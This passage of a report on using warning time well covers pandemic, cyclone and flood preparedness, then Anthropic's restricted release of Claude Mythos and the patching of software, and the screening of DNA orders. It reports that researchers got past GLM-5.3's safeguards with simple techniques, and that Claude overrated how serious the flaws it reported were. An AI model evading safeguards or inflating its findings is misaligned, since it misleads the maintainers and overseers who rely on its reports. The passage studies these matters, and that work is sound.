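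Later waves were much larger. By 2023 the country had confirmed 34.6 million cases and 30,605 deaths, according to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026). That is about 600 deaths per million people, less than a fifth of the American rate. Much of the advantage came from the early response, which gave the government time to vaccinate people before the huge Omicron wave. By September 2021, 70 percent of South Koreans had received a first dose, and the Omicron wave began only in January 2022.

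Preparation was only part of the reason for South Korea's success. South Koreans already wore masks against dust and air pollution, and the country had an unusually large number of hospital beds. But early testing depended directly on the changes made after MERS, and without that testing the country probably could not have controlled the Daegu outbreak so quickly.

### Taiwan after SARS

SARS infected 346 people in Taiwan in 2003 and killed 37, according to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020). The government had no way to coordinate its agencies during the outbreak. It then changed the law so that the cabinet could approve an epidemic command centre, whose commander directs government agencies at every level, state-owned companies and private organisations. It also opened a permanent headquarters in January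 2005, according to *The National Health Command Center* (Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare).

The command centre was in use before 2020. Press releases from Taiwan CDC, the country's disease control agency, show that the centre was meeting about the new H1N1 flu in April 2009, before Taiwan had any confirmed cases.

After SARS, Taiwan also required the central government, local governments and hospitals each to calculate and hold a 30-day reserve of protective equipment. A shared computer system tracked the stock, according to *Strategies for Supplying Personal Protective Equipment to Hospitals in Taiwan* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2022). As with the American stockpile, officials soon had trouble keeping enough equipment to avoid running out without letting it expire. In 2011 Taiwan CDC began regularly replacing its oldest stock and selling the old items to hospitals and local health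 authorities, which could use them before they expired. The sales recovered some of the cost.

When Taiwan confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 21 January 2020, the government had 44 million surgical masks and 1.93 million N95s, according to *Maintaining mask stockpiles in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiang, Chiang and Chiang, 2020). Per person, that was about twenty times as many surgical masks and about twice as many N95s as the US stockpile sent out that March.

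Even so, the surgical masks would have lasted less than a week at the first ration of two per person. They mattered because they were available while the government banned exports, took over the output of mask factories and paid for new production lines. By the end of February, Taiwan was making 5 million masks a day. Between January and July, hospitals used at least ten times as many N95s, gowns and protective suits as in the same period a year earlier, yet in July they had more than twice their required reserve of N95s.

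Officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day China reported the outbreak, and activated the command centre on 20 January. The national insurance system soon showed doctors which patients had recently travelled to China.

On 12 February Taiwan CDC decided to search the insurance records for people with severe flu-like illness who had tested negative for flu. It found 113 patients to test for the new virus. One man tested positive on 15 February and died that evening. Investigators then tested dozens of his relatives and other contacts and found three more cases, including a brother with no symptoms. By 18 February Taiwan had 22 confirmed cases, only five of them caught locally.

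A year later Taiwan had recorded just 919 cases and nine deaths, without a lockdown, according to *Sources of COVID-19-Related Information in People with Various Levels of Risk Perception*. Closed borders helped, and they are easier to enforce on an island than in most countries. The government also used phone signals to monitor people in quarantine and sent police after those who left home, so keeping cases low meant some loss of privacy and freedom.

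Taiwan used the warning from SARS very well, but it made poorer use of the extra year that its border controls provided. The government had obtained few vaccine doses, so few people were vaccinated when the virus began spreading widely in May 2021. Deaths reached 853 by late March 2022, according to *The Collateral Effect of COVID-19*, and Omicron then killed more than 10,000 people within the year.

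### Bangladesh's cyclone programme

Cyclones killed about 20,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1960 and 1961. The government responded by building 132 two-storey council offices whose upper floors could serve as shelters, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*. These were far too few for a low, crowded coast. In November 1970 the Bhola cyclone killed about 300,000 people.

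| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh | Main defences at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | about 300,000 | few shelters, no volunteer programme |
| Gorky, 1991 | about 139,000 | forecasts and volunteers, too few shelters |
| Sidr, 2007 | about 3,500 | forecasts, volunteers and many more shelters |
| Amphan, 2020 | about 20 | the same, plus warnings by mobile phone |

The first two death tolls come from *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* and the last two from *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*.

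After the 1970 cyclone, the government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. It now has about 76,000 volunteers in 3,801 village units, each with ten women and ten men, according to *Building Resilience from the Grassroots*. When forecasters expect a cyclone, the volunteers go round their villages with megaphones and hand-held sirens, then help children, pregnant women, disabled people and frail older people reach a shelter. Forecasters have issued bulletins on each storm's likely path since the 1980s.

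Warnings are much less useful to people who have nowhere safe to go. The 1991 cyclone killed more than 20,000 of the 110,000 people on the island of Kutubdia, nearly twenty years after the volunteer programme began. Shelters became central to the country's cyclone policy only after that storm, according to *Cyclone vulnerability assessment of the central coast of Bangladesh*. Storm surges cause most cyclone deaths, so a strong building with a raised floor protects people from the main danger.

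Comparing the death tolls of the 1970 and 1991 cyclones directly would give preparation too much credit, because the storms took different paths. The 1991 cyclone was the stronger of the two, a Category 5 rather than a Category 3, so storm strength can't explain why fewer people died that year. But a cyclone's path matters as much as its strength. *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods* describes a western coast with a mangrove forest that weakens a surge, a central coast with many exposed islands, and higher ground in the east. The 1970 storm struck the central islands, the worst possible place.

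The fall in deaths of more than 97 percent between the cyclones of 1991 and 2007 is the best evidence for the programme. Sidr, the 2007 cyclone, was nearly as strong as the earlier one, although part of it came ashore over the mangroves. Bangladeshis were also richer by 2007, with sturdier houses, better roads and more phones, and nobody has cleanly separated these effects from the programme's. But average incomes had less than doubled since 1991, which seems too small a change to explain most of a forty-fold fall in deaths. About six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in neighbouring Myanmar, another poor country, which had no comparable network of shelters and volunteers.

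The further fall to about 20 deaths in 2020 is much weaker evidence that preparation helped. Amphan had weakened before it reached land, and it came ashore in India, so Bangladesh escaped the worst of it.

The system still has weak points. In one cyclone-prone area, 92 percent of households knew how to evacuate, but more than 60 percent were unsure that they understood the warnings, according to *Households’ vulnerability assessment*. Some people also stay home when they should leave. The government estimated that it would need more than 7,000 shelters in its coastal districts by 2025.

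### The Dutch Delta Fund

The Netherlands has tried to protect its flood budget by law. According to a letter to parliament from the Delta Programme (2023), the Water Act requires a Delta Commissioner to propose a national programme every year. The programme covers the next six years in detail and the following six in outline. A dedicated Delta Fund pays for most of it, and regional water authorities pay half the cost of strengthening dikes.

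The law has kept the work going, but it does not guarantee enough money. The fund expects to have €27.4 billion for the programme until 2050, but the programme needs €30.8 billion, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* page. According to the 2026 budget papers on Rijksfinanciën, the Dutch public finance website, the government had withheld the fund's compensation for rising prices and moved about €225 million from 2027 to cover spending in 2026. Inflation can therefore reduce what this budget buys, much as it did with the American hospital grant.

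Funding does not guarantee finished work either. Nearly three quarters of the freshwater projects that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined from 2015 to 2021 ran late, according to its *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026).

In September 2026 the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, said the Netherlands had to at least double its total spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation, from about 1 percent of GDP to 2 percent (DutchNews (2026)). His job is water safety, so he has a reason to ask for more money for it. But Dutch law makes someone responsible for pointing out the gap, whereas no American official had to explain why nobody had replaced the masks used in 2009.

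### What kept the preparation going

Several features of these countries might explain why their preparations lasted, but each was also present somewhere that preparations lapsed.

| Feature | Where it seems to have helped | Where preparation lapsed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A law or permanent agency | Taiwan's command centre, the Delta Fund | Canada's public health agency |
| Regular use | South Korea's emergency test approvals | Canada's outbreak warning network |
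| Frequent smaller disasters | Bangladesh's cyclones | New Orleans before Katrina |
| Visible local benefits | Bangladesh's shelters and volunteers | Project Impact in the United States |

Canada is the most useful comparison because SARS killed 44 people in Toronto and hit the city about as hard as Taiwan. Canada then created a permanent Public Health Agency and built up stocks of protective equipment. It also had a respected network that searched the world for signs of outbreaks and issued about 1,500 warnings in the decade before COVID-19.

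Witek and Schwartz describe how these defences weakened. The government took control of budget and staff away from the agency's chief doctor. Spending on leased warehouses for the emergency stockpile fell from $7.7 million in 2010–11 to $2.5 million in 2019, and when one warehouse closed that year, officials threw away 2 million expired N95 masks. In late 2018, with no pandemic in sight, managers told the warning network to focus on domestic issues. A permanent agency and constant use were not enough to prevent this decline.

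The Canadian case also helps test the simpler explanation that South Korea did well only because MERS was recent. Witek and Schwartz cite a theory that vigilance begins to relax within a year or two of a disaster and has mostly gone after ten. South Korea faced COVID-19 only five years after MERS, too soon to test this theory, but Taiwan faced it seventeen years after SARS, as Canada did. A recent scare was also not enough to prepare the United States. Its Ebola scare came only a year before South Korea's MERS outbreak, although Ebola did far less damage there than MERS did in South Korea.

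Frequent disasters give people practice and make the danger hard to forget, but people don't always prepare. New Orleans had a flood or hurricane about every eleven years and kept building on low ground. Bangladesh has recorded about 70 deadly cyclones since 1797, roughly one every three years, yet it built only a few shelters after 1961 and too few after 1970. Repeated disasters seem to help most once people have a defence they can improve each time, as Bangladesh did by adding shelters to its warnings.

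Local benefits give people a reason to defend a programme before disaster strikes. A shelter that doubles as a council office is useful all year, and Taiwan's hospitals got masks they would have needed anyway. South Korea's preparations also helped its biotech companies, which were exporting test kits to more than 60 countries by April 2020. But local businesses and residents also supported Project Impact, and the Bush administration still cancelled it in 2001. Its supporters could not keep it going without the money that federal officials controlled.

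Witek and Schwartz recommend making preparedness agencies more independent, for example by having them answer to parliament instead of the government, or by requiring a large majority to overrule their advice. That would probably have helped Canada. But South Korea did well in early 2020 with an agency that was still part of a ministry, so independence is not essential.

The more convincing difference is how many people had to neglect the preparations before they failed. A few decisions in Ottawa were enough to weaken Canada's warning network and stockpile. In Taiwan, hospitals and local governments held their own reserves, and in Bangladesh thousands of village units would have had to stop working. South Korea fits less well, because its central government made most of the important decisions. It had also gone only five years without a major outbreak, so its preparations might have weakened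 if COVID-19 had come ten years later.

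## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and the patching of software

South Korea, Taiwan and Bangladesh built their defences after a disaster, but in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to give defenders time to prepare before one. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic kept the model from the public and let organisations that run important software use it first, so that they could repair their own code. The company and its critics have since published figures that give a rough idea of how well people used the time.

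### How long the delay lasted

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 partners access to it |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards |
| Mid-June | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, an open-weight model |
| Mid-August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, at first only for selected security partners |
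| By early September | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 |
| October | Several severe software flaws come to light in what some people call "Black October" |

Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, so the time gained by its restrictions and safeguards runs from then until a model without effective safeguards could do similar things. For the first nine weeks, the public could not use such a model. After that, people could use Fable 5, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could not choose when the period ended, because that depended on how fast its competitors caught up.

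The end date depends on what counts as catching up. Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 already matched Mythos at finding flaws, which would make the window about two months long. But an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February.

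GLM-5.3 has a better claim to matching Mythos. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of reproducing known flaws, and trailed only Fable 5 and an OpenAI model on a test of building attacks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged that it had crossed the Mythos threshold. Anthropic researchers agreed in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but outside researchers who later used the model to build attacks also met no refusals.

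One measurement suggests a longer window. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, released in August, scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. That was in January or February, before Mythos Preview. At that lag, an open-weight model would not match Mythos Preview until October or November.

The best estimate is therefore about five months, with two and seven as the outer limits. Five months is a short time to repair software. By industry convention, researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's makers 90 days before publishing it, so the window was shorter than two such periods. The next window may be even shorter. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models had closed part of the 6-to-10-month gap it measured in 2025.

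### Repairs by companies and by volunteers

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

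Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and companies build it into many of their products, but its maintainers are often volunteers. Progress on these projects was much slower.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
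| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and serious flaws among those checked | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired only 14 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, partly because many of the reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Anthropic also suspected that it had missed some repairs, because maintainers do not always announce them. But it accepted that the low figure partly reflected a real problem. Several maintainers had told the company that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

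### Why the November figures mislead

The figures looked much worse by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure".

The count excludes the partners' repairs to their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs, more than the 217 in the records. The partners' repairs are the most successful part of the work but also the hardest to check, because nobody outside the project knows how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws are now fixed.

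Most of the 37,966 findings are also unconfirmed, and Anthropic had not reported most of them to anyone who could fix them. The share that maintainers have fixed depends heavily on which findings one counts.

| Findings counted | Fixed | Total | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers, May | 75 | 530 | 14% |
| Findings fixed or waiting with maintainers, September | 202 | 2,298 | 9% |
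| Findings made public, November | 217 | 7,349 | 3% |
| All findings, November | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% |

The first two rows are the fairest test of maintainers, because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The last row mainly shows how much Anthropic had found but not yet checked.

Anthropic's own records differ on how many flaws have been repaired. In September its public dashboard showed 421, while its ledger of individual findings marked only 202 as fixed (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches, so the 15 new fixes in two months may partly reflect slow bookkeeping. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November article, had by then traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

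VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it has a commercial reason to argue that most new findings matter little. But some of its criticisms hold up. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates of flaws already found and had withdrawn another 419. Claude also exaggerated how serious flaws were, and maintainers still had to read those reports. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious, while maintainers called only 51.3 percent serious.

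### Too few people to check and repair

This backlog built up because people had to confirm that each flaw was real, write a report on it, design a repair and test it, not because anyone forgot or lacked interest. Maintainers who ask for fewer reports are reading the ones they get, and Anthropic said openly in May that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. Six security companies did most of the confirming, and by 22 May they had worked through just over a quarter of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious.

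A rough calculation suggests that checking reports delayed patching more than making the repairs did, at least for serious flaws. If the rest of the 6,202 were confirmed at the same rate as the first 1,752, about 3,900 of the total were real and serious. Spread evenly over 1,000 projects, that is about four each, or eight weeks of work at two weeks per repair. Maintainers could have finished within the five months if they had received confirmed reports at the start. But the flaws were surely not spread evenly, and a volunteer with forty would have needed far longer.

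Companies that repaired their own code moved much faster. They had paid staff who knew the code and did not need to coordinate with strangers. In the spring, Anthropic released a tool that searches a company's software for flaws and proposes repairs. Customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, though many of those may have been minor.

More money could have eased the shortage, though not quickly. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in model credits. These mainly helped with finding flaws, which had already become easy, although the same models can also help write and test repairs. Anthropic also formed a partnership with an open-source security foundation to help maintainers sort through reports. But reviewers have to learn a project's code before they can judge a flaw in it, and like the epidemiologists in American health departments, they take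 months to replace or train.

In October, Anthropic switched to offering a scanning service to projects that wanted it, which moved much of the checking from its own reviewers to the projects' maintainers. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess. Curl is an unusually hard test because experts have examined its code so often, but reading 34 reports to find six minor flaws is a poor use of a volunteer's time.

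During the window, the partners passed at least three of the four tests for using a warning well. They knew of a defence, had the means to apply it and did the work. Open-source projects mostly lacked the means, because they had too few people. Some of the companies that depend on their code could have paid for more people, so the industry as a whole partly wasted the time, though the volunteers did not.

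### The October flaws

The most serious of the October flaws were two in PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70 percent of websites. They could let an attacker take control of a web server. Researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found them with AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026). CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* reports that the researchers found the flaws before any hackers did.

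After news of the flaws leaked on 20 October, the PHP project moved its emergency release of the repair forward by a day, from 22 to 21 October (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026)). Of the roughly 1.5 million servers that reported their PHP version, 59 percent ran one too old to receive repairs, although it was not yet clear whether the flaws affected all of those versions.

An audit had already found one of the two flaws in 2024. The PHP developers did not fix it because they had more pressing problems, could not agree on a repair and did not see how anyone could use it in a real attack. That judgement was reasonable in 2024 but is much less safe now, because an AI model can spend days trying to build an attack that no human expert would have had time for. Other projects probably have old lists of theoretical flaws that are worth reviewing again.

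AI's part in the rest of Black October is less clear. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) reported that GitLab, a service that companies use to store and manage code, fixed two flaws of the highest severity that month. Commentators often mention them together with the PHP flaws, but a flaw's severity does not show how it was found. Only the PHP flaws have a well-documented link to AI, and the models involved were closed ones used by defenders. The month's events are therefore poor evidence that GLM-5.3 had helped attackers. They do show that two critical flaws were still unpatched in software behind most of the web when the five-month window ended.

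Attackers soon tried to use the PHP flaws. The first well-confirmed success came a few days after the leak, on a decoy computer set up by researchers (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). By 27 October people were already complaining that the warnings had been slow to come true. Suspected Chinese hackers also used an AI-assisted attack to take over 25 servers and break into a network linked to the US government (The Hacker News, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*).

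Publishing a repair can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, and they can exploit it until users install the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this by giving GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. Within 48 hours, the model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing per version. Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000, so a beginner could not simply have copied it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after the team had spent a similar amount on them.

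Firefox was one of Project Glasswing's best results, and even there, finding and fixing flaws in bulk had limits. Each of Mozilla's 271 repairs closed a hole permanently, but publishing a repair also gave attackers a short time to exploit the hole before users received the update. Faster updates reduce this risk more than better searching does. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which Ament and colleagues thought might still be too slow. The developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, also thought the hard part that remained was getting repairs to users.

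### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, it warned that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, so outsiders had good reason to check its claims.

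Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring how well a model can build attacks on known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's claim was therefore well founded as far as building attacks is concerned.

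The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But the organisations had begun spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos found better problems than the tools his project had used before. Epoch thought the model's main advantage here was that it raised fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers time.

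Tests on whole networks also left room for doubt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos did clearly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. However, as the journalist Quinn emphasised, AISI could not tell whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. Its simulated networks were easier to attack than those of a well-run bank.

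The release of GLM-5.3 was then closer to a real test. In early autumn, more than a month after anyone could download it, Lambert saw little sign that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden collapse. On 30 October, he quoted and reconsidered this passage (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He still largely agreed with it but was "nervous about it", and no longer thought "fine" quite described the expensive, turbulent period he expected. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted instability rather than disaster.

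GLM-5.3 does not clearly show what would have happened in April, because defenders had had five months to make repairs. A quiet September could mean that the danger was small or that the repairs had worked. This problem, the preparedness paradox, also complicates the Y2K debate. But it is a weaker defense of Anthropic's warning than it might seem, because most of the open-source findings were still unrepaired in September and attackers apparently did little with them. Unless the partners' own repairs made nearly all the difference, Lambert was probably right that a leak in April would not have been a catastrophe.

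He had less support for drawing a conclusion so early. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and a break-in may go unnoticed for months. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack, as Lambert pointed out, so the damage may build up gradually.

Another reason for doubt is VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers use only a small share of all published flaws, and defenders had a head start on these. The figure suggests that most of the flaws were not urgent, but it is little evidence about flaws that an attacker with a similar model might find and keep secret.

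Wiblin, one of the people Lambert criticised, put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). In December security reporters were still asking whether the PHP flaws had caused an emergency or "mass hysteria" (Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The evidence so far best supports the view that Mythos was a real advance in building attacks, but that the predictions of immediate disaster were too strong. The case for a delay did not depend on those predictions, because even a moderate rise in attacks would be expensive across most of the world's software, and a few months' delay did the public little harm.

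### What governments did with the time

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian government networks and helps companies, states and towns protect theirs. It was much weakened by the time of the restricted release. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its staff, had left or lost their jobs since the start of the Trump administration. The agency had no confirmed director. Its acting director planned to hire about 300 people, but the White House's 2027 budget, published the month Project Glasswing began, proposed cutting the agency's funding by more than $700 million and eliminating almost 900 more posts. The proposal was unchanged in mid-October, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026).

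CISA did not get full access to Mythos Preview until about the second week of June (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By then two of the five months had passed, and Anthropic was releasing a similar model to the public. Technology officials at other agencies complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get the model or use it (Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

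The government did take some useful steps. On 10 June CISA ordered civilian agencies to set their repair deadlines by risk instead of treating all flaws alike (Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days* links the shorter deadline to the growing threat from AI. The order was cheap and quick, and it addressed the right problem, the delay between a repair's release and its installation. CISA gave agencies until 29 October to deal with the PHP flaws, eight days after the repair came out (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

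The government also started Gold Eagle, a programme that uses AI to help coordinate the handling of software flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that officials had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. That would be valuable because Claude rates nine in ten flaws as serious, while maintainers agree about only half.

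A fully staffed CISA could have helped hospitals, towns and utilities find out which of their systems were running old software, though it could not have repaired PHP or checked thousands of open-source findings by itself. State and local officials said that the agency had instead become slower to respond and offered less support. Money was not the obstacle, since the White House wanted to spend less on the agency than before. Most of the staff had gone before anyone outside Anthropic knew about Mythos, but the White House ignored the warning when it kept seeking further cuts through the summer and autumn. Like the cancellation of the flu vaccines, this was deliberate rather than neglectful, but it looks like the clearest waste of the time that Anthropic had gained by restricting the release. Nobody has measured how much harm it caused, and in August Democratic members of Congress asked GAO,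 the audit office, to find out.

On 26 October, five days after the PHP patch came out, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the agency's new strategy for rebuilding. The strategy schedules a year-long review of what CISA can do, more than twice as long as the window that had just closed.

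## AI biology safeguards and the screening of DNA orders

By late 2026 outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos by counting software flaws, repairs and break-ins. AI developers have also warned about biological weapons, but no attack has shown whether they were right, and the developers' safeguards are meant to prevent one. One of the main defences outside the models is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which scientists proposed long before chatbots became a concern.

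### What the developers said about the risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, its strictest protections up to then. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these were meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop thieves from copying its files. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests the model had been better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. He said of someone trying to make a dangerous virus that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (article copied on Longterm Wiki).

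RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* noted at the time that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections. Anthropic later called the step "a precautionary decision", taken because the model's rising test scores meant the company could no longer rule out the danger.

OpenAI published its own warning four weeks later, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). The company expected coming models to reach its "High" level, meaning they could meaningfully help people with only basic training to create a biological or chemical threat. BGR reported that its o3 model was still below that level, and OpenAI promised not to release a High model until it was confident that it had reduced the risk enough. It also said it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards (BABL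 AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025)). Its head of safety said the safeguards needed "near perfection", with staff quickly catching whatever the automatic filters missed (Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025)). In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

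By 2026, biology safeguards had become a normal part of releasing an AI model. The safeguards that pass some Claude Fable 5 requests to a weaker model also cover biology, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026. Two months later, it warned in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that advanced biological capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming more widely available.

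Both companies were warning of a possibility. A careful developer should add safeguards before it has proof, but a legislator who reads "might be possible" learns little about how likely an attack is. The companies also gain from looking powerful and responsible. But strict biology filters annoy paying scientists, which is some evidence that the companies' worry was sincere.

### How screening works

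Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that build it to order. In 2002 researchers in New York State showed that they could make a working virus from DNA they had bought, using the virus's published genetic sequence. One of them said they had meant it as a warning. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how DNA companies then began checking orders voluntarily.

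A typical check has four steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If the software finds a match, an expert looks at it, because many harmless sequences resemble harmful ones.
3. The company confirms who the customer is and, for a worrying sequence, whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it, reports anything suspicious to the authorities, and keeps a record.

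Companies do not automatically refuse an order that produces a match, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order such a sequence. Expert review of matches is the expensive part of screening, and its cost has become a larger share of each sale because the price of DNA has fallen steeply. Customers also worry about exposing their designs, so one free system compares orders with the database while both are encrypted.

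Screening DNA orders matters most when an AI model's safeguards fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try to get a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Safeguards stop 90 of them, and screening stops 70 percent of the rest, or 7 people. If the safeguards failed completely, screening would stop 70.

| Situation | Stopped by safeguards | Stopped by screening | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
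| Safeguards only | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Safeguards and screening | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| Screening only | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Screening stops seven people while the safeguards work and 70 after the safeguards fail. The example assumes that people who get past the safeguards are no better than others at getting past screening, which is probably optimistic.

### The American rules from 2006 to 2026

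In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested letting researchers spend federal money only with DNA companies that followed them. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010, partly because guidance is easier to update than a law and needs no regulator. Officials began to revise the guidance in 2018, let the work lapse, started again in 2020 and finished in October 2023.

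A binding screening rule came through AI policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and told funding agencies to enforce it. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released in April 2024, said that it "helps manage the risks of AI". Researchers with federal life sciences money would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that screened. The first stage would begin on 26 April 2025 and a stricter one on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

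President Trump withdrew the AI order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. Its requirements were due to start on 26 April. On 5 May Trump signed a separate order on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Epstein and colleagues say the new order overrode the requirements and left it uncertain what would happen next.

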